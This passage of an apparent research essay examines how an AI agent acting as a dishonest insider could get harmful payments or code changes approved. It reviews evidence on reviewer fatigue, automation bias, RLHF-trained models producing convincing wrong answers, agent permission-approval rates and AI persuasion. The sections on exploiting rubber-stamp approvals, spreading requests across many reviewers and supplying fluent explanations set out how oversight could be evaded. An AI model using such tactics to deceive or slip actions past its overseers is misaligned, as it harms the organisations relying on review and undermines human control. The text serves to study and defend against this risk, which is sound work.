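| None | 55.6% | 12.4% |
| From a fellow GP | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| From a specialist | 73.8% | 24.0% |

More than half of the doctors would have prescribed sleeping tablets without the specialist's bad advice (first row). The advice raised the rate by 18 percentage points, to three-quarters. For antibiotics, it roughly doubled a much lower rate. Doctors with more than ten years in practice followed the specialist at least as often as the others.

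The fellow GP's advice had no such effect, and even made doctors less likely to prescribe sleeping tablets, which Stoffel and colleagues had not expected. These doctors were choosing whose advice to accept, and a specialist usually knows more about his own field. The cases were hypothetical, and prescribing a sleeping tablet against guidelines is a much smaller lapse than approving a fraud. Still, a sensible habit of deferring to experts also lets through their mistakes, and presumably their lies.

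### Plausible explanations

Kerviel's explanations at Société Générale were often poor, and his colleagues accepted them anyway. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, a 1978 paper by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, tested whether people accept an empty reason as readily as a real one. Someone approached 120 people at a university photocopier in New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("I have to make copies").

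When the person asking to use the photocopier first had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, 60% agreed to the request with no reason, 94% with a real reason and 93% with an empty one. When the person asking had more pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or an empty one, and 42% with a real reason. The experiment was small, and people at a photocopier have no duty to check anything. But it suggests that a poor explanation can succeed when a request looks minor, as the queries about Kerviel's trades did to his colleagues, and that people start to examine reasons once they can see that a request will inconvenience them.

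Auditors can also be swayed by the manner of the person giving an explanation. After rating the finance chief in the video, the 140 auditors assessed ten more of his statements. In one, he gave a reassurance that the new executives were keeping up the share price without aggressive accounting. On the same eleven-point scale, inexperienced auditors rated this statement 7.7 as a sign of fraud when it came from the rude finance chief and 5.7 when it came from the pleasant one. His remarks about competition in the industry got almost the same rating whether he was rude or pleasant. His manner mattered mainly when he talked about the management, where the auditors had little to go on except his word. Experienced auditors showed almost no such difference.

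The medium of an explanation also affects how closely auditors question it. In an experiment reported in University of San Diego's *Auditor-Client Communications*, auditors who received a client's explanation on video were less likely to follow it up, and planned significantly fewer questions, than auditors who received it by email. This is in tension with the advice to send juniors to ask in person. A face-to-face answer may contain more information, but an auditor can reread an email and notice that it does not answer her question.

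These experiments measure trust, planned questions and ratings of risk. They give good reason to think that explanations make people less wary, but they don't show how often auditors accept false explanations in real audits, or how often fraud goes undetected as a result. An auditor who accepts a weak answer in an experiment might still discover the problem through another test of the accounts.

### Rare targets and missed flaws

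Reviewers also miss things when nobody is trying to influence them, partly because harmful cases are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers in a laboratory looked at cluttered pictures of objects and reported whether each contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who seldom found one became quicker to decide that a picture had none.

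Some of these misses may have been slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants take back an answer they had given too quickly, and the effect largely disappeared. If slips explained all the misses, a company could solve the problem by letting reviewers correct their answers.

A study of radiologists suggests that reviewers miss a larger share of bad cases when such cases are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe used a seeded test, in which researchers place known bad cases among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.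 Six radiologists later reviewed the same hundred cases in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed 12%.

These were specialists doing their ordinary work, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The two settings differed in other ways too. For example, radiologists may concentrate harder in a special session than on a busy day. Still, if harmful payments or code changes are much rarer than one in a hundred, as they probably are in most organisations, reviewers work under conditions at least as unfavourable as the worst in Wolfe's laboratory. Reading a payment request is a different task from scanning a picture, so the 30% is not an estimate of what an accounts manager would miss.

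There is more direct evidence for software. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application that had seven known ones. On average the developers found between two and three, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better.

These developers knew they were looking for security flaws, unlike an ordinary colleague reading a routine change. Larissa Braz and colleagues examined that difference in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). They gave 146 people, most of them professionals with at least three years' experience, code containing a common and well-documented flaw. Many who missed it at first found it after the researchers warned them it was there, but sixty still could not find it.

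*Less Is More* (2022), a second experiment by Braz and colleagues with 150 participants, reported that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a flaw. Adding a detailed checklist brought no significant further improvement. Neither group of researchers tested deliberate sabotage. An insider who can choose where to put a flaw, and make it look like an ordinary mistake, would presumably get it past reviewers more often.

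This evidence is in some ways more useful for an argument about insiders than the experiments on rapport. It comes largely from professionals, it counts misses directly, and it shows that reviewers miss a substantial share of problems even when nobody tries to persuade them. An insider who got a harmful change past a tired colleague would succeed partly because reviewing is hard under ordinary conditions.

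### Are people easily fooled?

Research on lie detection can make people seem gullible. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 judges. The judges watched, heard or read a statement and decided whether it was true, without special training or outside evidence. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Most of the judges were students, but police officers and other professionals did no better.

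This result shows a limit on what a reviewer can learn from a person's manner. It does not show that reviewers will believe anything, because the experimenters left the judges almost nothing else to use. The judges could not call a bank, consult a colleague or compare the story with last month's records, and many of the liars had little at stake. A security officer interviewing a suspected spy has more to work with, though the interview with Ana Montes shows that he may still not have enough.

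In *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), the psychologist Timothy Levine argues more broadly that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true. They become suspicious only in response to a trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, a strange manner, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. If the trigger is weak, they may go back to believing.

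On this account, the truth-default is a sensible habit because most people are honest most of the time. Suppose one statement in a hundred is a lie. A manager who judged as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants would disbelieve about 39 of the 99 honest statements and still miss the lie more than half the time. A manager who believed everyone would make only one mistake and would be easier to work with, but that mistake might be ruinous.

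Levine's work also fits how the famous insiders were discovered. For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked about 200 students how they had discovered a lie in their own lives. Most had relied on other people, physical evidence or a confession, and often learned the truth long afterwards. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. The students could not report lies they had never discovered, so the study doesn't measure how many lies succeed.

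Levine's critics include the psychologist Chris Street, who argues that people have no automatic tendency to believe. He thinks they make an informed guess from the context when they lack better clues, and they usually guess that the speaker is honest because honesty is common. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in practice, and under either one, a reviewer will probably accept a plausible request from a colleague who seems honest.

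Hugo Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) is a more serious challenge to the idea that people are easily fooled. Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues that humans could not have come to depend so heavily on communication if anyone could make them believe anything. He says they evolved "open vigilance", which means they compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the reasons for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and means them well. When these checks give no clear answer, people tend to keep their existing beliefs, so in his view they more often trust too little than too much.

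Mercier's best evidence concerns mass persuasion. He argues that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and seem powerful because they often tell people what they already wanted to hear. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found support for this in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), which combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign calls, visits and advertisements had, on average, no effect on which candidate voters chose in a general election.

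That is strong evidence against the idea that a clever message can make almost anyone do almost anything, but it applies less to a manager reading a payment request. A campaign wants a voter to give up a preference she already holds, and she knows the campaign wants her vote. The manager usually has no prior opinion about the supplier's bank account, and the clerk appears to want only what the company wants.

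Levine and Mercier disagree about how actively people check what they hear, but most of the things Mercier expects people to check, such as a motive to lie or a conflict with known facts, are also things Levine expects to trigger suspicion. Both would expect people to resist an implausible claim from a stranger who wants something, and to accept a plausible one from a colleague who has been right before. A long-serving clerk who makes a dishonest request passes most of Mercier's checks, because he is competent, his earlier requests were honest and nothing in this one conflicts with what the manager knows.

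In the experiments on working professionals, people used reasonable clues about whom and what to believe, which fits this picture better than general gullibility does. Robertson's auditors were warier of flattery from a client with a strong motive. The English doctors gave more weight to a specialist than to another GP. The nurses who knew Valium could check the order against their own knowledge, while Hofling's nurses had only a label and a doctor's voice to judge an unfamiliar drug. A dishonest insider can do his ordinary job well until the day he misuses it, and so supply most of the clues that an honest one supplies without trying.

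## Decide which of these tactics an AI system can use

An AI agent that prepares payments or writes code can also do its ordinary job well until it does something harmful. But it can't chair a stock exchange, or mention a father's death when a manager asks about its holidays, so the human cases don't automatically apply to it. Rapport, deference and plausible explanations each worked partly because of the reviewer's habits and partly because of who the insider was. Those habits stay the same when the insider is an AI, unless reviewers treat AIs differently.

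Most of the useful experiments come from medicine and software. A manager approving payments may behave differently from a radiologist, but both are trained people deciding whether to accept work they did not do.

### Rapport

Jia Tan won Lasse Collin's confidence at xz Utils mostly by being useful, and an AI agent can be useful every day. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports two people's impressions, rather than measurements, of why staff might trust AI too much. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer of a Connecticut bank, says AI output is now so good that the system seems to understand things better than the staff do, and he can see how checks might lapse. The consultant Leigh Coney adds that people who pushed their company to adopt AI may unconsciously resist evidence that it is unreliable.

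AI models also tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with or flatter their users more than the facts justify. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) traces this partly to training, because human raters are more likely to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering to be reliable.

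In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

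The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects barely changed when the researchers controlled for personality and attitudes to AI.

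This shows that an agreeable model can gain trust in a single conversation. But these people wanted advice about themselves and had no duty to check anything, so it is weak evidence about a reviewer whose job is to find mistakes.

Sycophancy could even help a reviewer catch a harmful action. Kerviel always had another answer when a colleague questioned a trade. A sycophantic agent might instead concede that the trade looked wrong, since several studies have found that models change their position when a user argues with them. An agreeable manner would therefore help get a harmful action approved mainly when the reviewer already wanted to approve it, which might be quite often, because approving is less work.

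A reviewer may be less wary of compliments from an AI than from a human. In Robertson's experiment, auditors complied less with an ingratiating client who had a strong reason to influence them, and an AI agent has no bonus that depends on the accounts. This is a guess from an experiment on humans, so it deserves little weight.

### Deference

An AI system has no rank, but people often defer to machines anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Psychologists studied it in aviation, medicine and the armed forces long before chatbots existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who explained that people have limited attention and give less of it to a system that seems to be working well.

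A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects professionals against automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

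Doctors who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 20. The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed set had errors in only three. If it made no difference to scores on the other three, the drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points, twice the overall gap.

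Doctors could choose whether to consult the AI. About 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, so some doctors in the flawed-advice group may never have seen an error. But the comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores. The trial therefore measures how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the harm compared with no advice could be smaller.

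An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
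|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This design resembles an insider's career, with a record of good work followed by selected failures. But according to the review, the AI was simulated, so the figures do not describe any product in use. The radiologists were also grading suspicion on a standard scale, and a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer.

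Two recent studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found far less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the proportion of tumour cells before seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make them adopt the AI's wrong judgements more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

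*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. Only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the AI's errors. The 10% is the better guide to what a reviewer would let through, because the 0.2% also depends on how often the AI was wrong, and an AI that chose when to be wrong could err more often.

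Timing may explain part of the difference between these studies. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which both lay people and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. The specialists estimating tumour cells had already committed to a number. A manager who opens a payment request that an agent has filled in sees the agent's answer first.

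Doctors also behave differently in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers found no detectable difference between doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying what the chatbot had written, but the researchers did not plant wrong advice to see whether anyone would notice.

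In most of this evidence, people who knew the subject better were harder to mislead. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they still followed many of them. In the study that Columbia describes, physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to let it replace their own. Kerviel's replies in trading jargon put the support team at Société Générale in the same position as the lay people.

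AI systems could put many more reviewers in that position, because companies have good reason to use them for work that the available staff can't do or can't do quickly. Patrick Hall, of the George Washington University School of Business, gives American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and leaves a person 11 hours of checking. A bank that allowed 11 hours for checking would lose the time it hoped to save, so it has a reason to allow less. With less time, even a reviewer who could find an error may have to trust the system.

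### Plausible explanations

Kerviel's explanations worked partly because he supplied them promptly, and a language model can supply a fluent explanation for almost anything within seconds. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent explanations make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Explanations also do not reliably protect people from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

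A model's explanations may also become convincing through a kind of training that human insiders don't go through. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The developers want correct and helpful answers, but the training rewards answers that look correct to the raters.

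Suppose a share *c* of the answers is correct, and raters approve a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

approval rate = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

Here *f* is the pass rate for wrong answers. If half the answers are correct and raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 65%. Training could raise that rate by making more answers correct. It could also raise it to 75% with no more correct answers, by making the wrong ones convincing enough that *f* rises from 40% to 60%. Training favours whichever change is easier to find. This can happen without the model knowing that an answer is false or intending to deceive anyone.

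Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a program. The evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers about the passages before RLHF and 65.1% after it. For wrong programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though the models had barely improved at the tasks.

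The evaluators spent about as long as before, and the students wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models' wrong answers were more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests people tend to write, even when they failed harder ones.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, weakens this result considerably. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The second model, which predicted ratings, never saw the passages. Training therefore had almost no way to raise *c* in the formula, so it is unsurprising that *f* rose.

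Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two passage experiments with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the predicted ratings no longer climbed while accuracy fell. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the predicted ratings still did not climb while accuracy fell. The original effect therefore seems fragile. However, they did not repeat the tests on human evaluators, and they examined the programming task only briefly.

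Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They stand by their claim, saying that they withheld the passages to imitate people who lack the time to check long documents, and that cutting text short is common in training. Their defence reasonably describes some reviewers, but in making it they give up much of the claim that standard training has this effect. A developer who gives the model and its raters enough information may get a more accurate model instead.

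The dispute is over the size of the effect in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, but in a marketplace test the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

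A reviewer is in the most danger when the right answer is hard for the model to find and hard for her to check. The explanation she gets then comes from a process that rewarded sounding right, so it is poor evidence even if the system has no aim of its own.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask permission before they act, so developers can measure how often users approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take some other step, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

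The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, one reviewer could reject all ten along with 290 harmless requests, while another could approve all ten and reject 300 harmless ones. Both would approve 97% of requests overall, but their approval rates for dangerous requests would be 0% and 100%. Anthropic says that most of the requests are probably safe. Users do reject some plans, although they may do so simply because they wanted something else.

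Measuring the pass rate requires a seeded test, and Anthropic commissioned one. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, so the pass rate was 86.4%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

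These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also published the figures to promote an automatic check that replaces most of these requests, which gives it a reason to present human review as poor. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the 97% because it is a count of failures on known bad cases in a large sample.

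Hardly any persuasion was involved. Anthropic describes no special story to justify the command and no attempt to win the tester's confidence, and the command was obviously dangerous. Most testers approved it anyway, probably because they had stopped reading. Tony Garcia, a security chief interviewed in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, expects overwhelmed reviewers to be a bigger threat than manipulated ones. His company's agents can produce dozens of code changes a day, and he thinks people will eventually approve them just to get them done.

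An agent sometimes has no reviewer to win over, because the user has turned off its permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests off, and that 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about a kind of command.

### What does not carry over

An AI has no career, rank or friendships outside work. It cannot have spent decades building a reputation like Madoff's, and junior employees don't have to fear that it will complain about them to their boss. The young auditors in Bennett and Hatfield's study avoided asking questions of an older, more experienced controller, but a reviewer can ask an AI agent basic questions without embarrassment, so this obstacle should largely disappear. Pressure can still come from the people who want the AI to succeed. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company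 Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that staff whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI.

A company can also record everything an AI agent writes to its reviewers, whereas much of what a human insider says leaves no trace. Martin and Mercer count the ability to trace and review a system's outputs as part of what makes it trustworthy. Records help only if someone reads them, though. Société Générale had Kerviel's emails all along, but nobody put them together until after the loss.

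Testing is a bigger advantage. Before giving a model access to payments, a company can put it in the same tempting situation a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. No employer could do this with a job applicant. Even if the model passes a thousand independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that met similar situations a million times would fail about 3,000 times. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the tests.

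Some people trust machines less than they trust colleagues. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians were often sceptical of an AI's diagnosis because they could not see how it had gathered its evidence. It concluded that they were unlikely to accept one in a high-risk case without a transparent justification. This sensible scepticism should make an AI insider's task harder than a trusted colleague's. But people can say one thing about AI and do another, and the Pakistani doctors followed bad advice despite their training. Demanding a justification also protects a reviewer only if she checks it, since Wen and colleagues' models invented evidence that evaluators found convincing.

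Other differences favour the AI. A clerk usually deals with a handful of managers, but copies of one model may deal with thousands of reviewers at once. If each of 1,000 reviewers received one harmful request and had a 1% chance of approving it, about ten requests would get through. A clerk who made one such request to a single manager would most likely fail. But the AI's attempt would also produce about 990 refusals, any of which could lead a reviewer to report it, and a company that discovered one bad copy could suspend them all. Reaching many reviewers therefore helps most when a refused request looks like an ordinary mistake that nobody reports.

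Punishment does not deter an AI as it does a person. A clerk who thinks about diverting a payment has to consider prison, his family and whether anyone will employ him again. Martin and Mercer point out that wanting to keep a job is an obvious reason for a person to obey management, but not an obvious one for a language model. They also observe that AI systems do not hold grudges against their managers, so they lack a familiar human motive for betrayal. A developer can retrain a model or shut it down, but it isn't safe to assume that this threat restrains the model as the threat of prison restrains a clerk.

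The evidence that AI systems have an equivalent of each tactic is strongest for deference and weakest for rapport with reviewers at work. The last row of the table may matter more than the others, although it is not a tactic.

| Tactic | Human form | AI form | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport | Friendly contact, favours and years of useful work | Daily usefulness and agreeable answers | Weak for reviewers: Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised trust, but they studied personal advice |
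| Deference | Rank, reputation or expertise | Automation bias, especially when the reviewer knows less than the system | Strong that wrong advice misleads some professionals; estimates of how often vary widely |
| Plausible explanation | A prompt excuse, jargon or a forged document | Fluent reasons from a model whose training rewarded approval | Moderate: the incentive is widely accepted, but the main experiment had serious flaws |
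| None (routine approval) | A busy manager signs without checking | A user approves one more request from an agent | Fairly strong for coding agents: one large seeded test, which Anthropic published to promote its own product |

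## Check what tests of AI persuasion measured

An AI agent can get a harmful action approved without out-arguing anyone. But the strong reading of the argument, that an AI could talk almost any reviewer into almost anything, would seem less far-fetched if an AI could also out-argue the best human persuaders. Researchers have tested whether it can by having AI systems and humans try to persuade the same people and comparing how many minds each changed.

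### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders, including unusually strong ones. In four experiments, 6,923 people recruited online held almost 19,000 text conversations with either an AI or one of 295 humans. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers.

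In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

The AI models moved opinions by about 14 points on average. The debaters fell 6 points short of that, although they had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. The 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, fell short by nearly the same amount. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. The tool narrowed the gap to about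 4 points.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. They first talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's 14.7p lead is much more certain, but the canvassers had to type, which is probably not how they usually raise money.

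So superhuman persuasion exists, at least when strangers exchange text messages. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better. But the effect is much weaker than "superhuman" suggests. On average, someone who rated a policy at 40 would have ended up at about 54.

Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A temporary effect could still harm a company with an AI insider, because a manager who changes her mind a month after approving a transfer cannot get the money back.

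The donation result is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Donors gave up part of a bonus, but they lost £1 at most, and many were presumably glad to help a children's charity.

### Speed, length and accuracy

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length.

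| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |

At human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (second and third rows). It still moved opinions by roughly 10 points, which made it as good as some of the best human persuaders but no longer superhuman. The researchers limited speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. They also slowed the humans slightly by preventing them from pasting prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply.

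Longer messages contained more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

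An earlier study, since published in *Science*, compared AI models with one another and pointed to the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive.

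Giving a model information about the participant's views or background added less than half a point on average. If the same is true outside politics, an AI insider would gain little from studying its reviewer's personality.

Training mattered more. The researchers had a small model, with a persuasive effect of about 6 points, draft at least a dozen replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the effect to about 9 points, matching a far larger model that had no such help. A system can therefore be persuasive without being among the most capable.

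More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

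A dishonest insider, by contrast, needs the manager to believe one particular false claim, for example that a supplier has changed its bank account. Thirty true statements about the supplier might make her more inclined to believe it, but they won't help if she checks whether the account has changed.

### Why other comparisons found no advantage

Earlier reviews found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) reached that conclusion from 121 experiments on systems such as virtual assistants and robot journalists. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven newer studies with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between language models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, but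 the studies' results varied far more than chance would explain.

The length of the exchange probably explains part of this variation. Seven of the twelve comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues combined used a single written message, which a human can take as long as she needs to write. In conversation, a fast writer has an advantage. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The meta-analysis also covered older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

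The topic may matter too. Hölbling and colleagues found that language models did better on health than on politics after accounting for the model and the type of exchange. But they fitted five effects to only twelve results, a risk they acknowledge, and the same calculation implausibly ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4. These individual findings therefore deserve little weight.

Results also depend on the human baseline and on what the audience knows. An AI that beats unpaid volunteers may have beaten people who weren't trying very hard. An AI may also do worse when people know it is an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, found studies in which AI was more persuasive than humans, less persuasive, and equally persuasive. It suggests that distrust of AI-written messages sometimes gives humans the advantage. The debaters and canvassers had money at stake, and their audience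 did not know which partners were AIs, so neither low effort nor the audience's knowledge explains why they lost to AI.

### A quiz with right answers

Whether a supplier has changed its bank account is a question with a right answer, unlike a matter of opinion about policy. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on questions with a right answer, which makes their experiment more like a review. They paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. A partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who was also paid for success, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be unhelpful, but they were not allowed to search the web.

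When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so Claude's arguments didn't cause all of those wrong answers. They lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the humans' arguments did. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, also misled people more often than the humans had, but it had no significant advantage overall.

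On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, and this lead fell by about one point with each further question. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with human persuaders did not significantly reduce how often people followed them.

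This is encouraging for a reviewer who deals with the same agent every day, if she catches it at least once. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so the quiz takers had many chances to catch it. An agent that made one dishonest request in a thousand would give a reviewer far fewer chances, and its honest requests would build her trust in the meantime.

### From the public to professional reviewers

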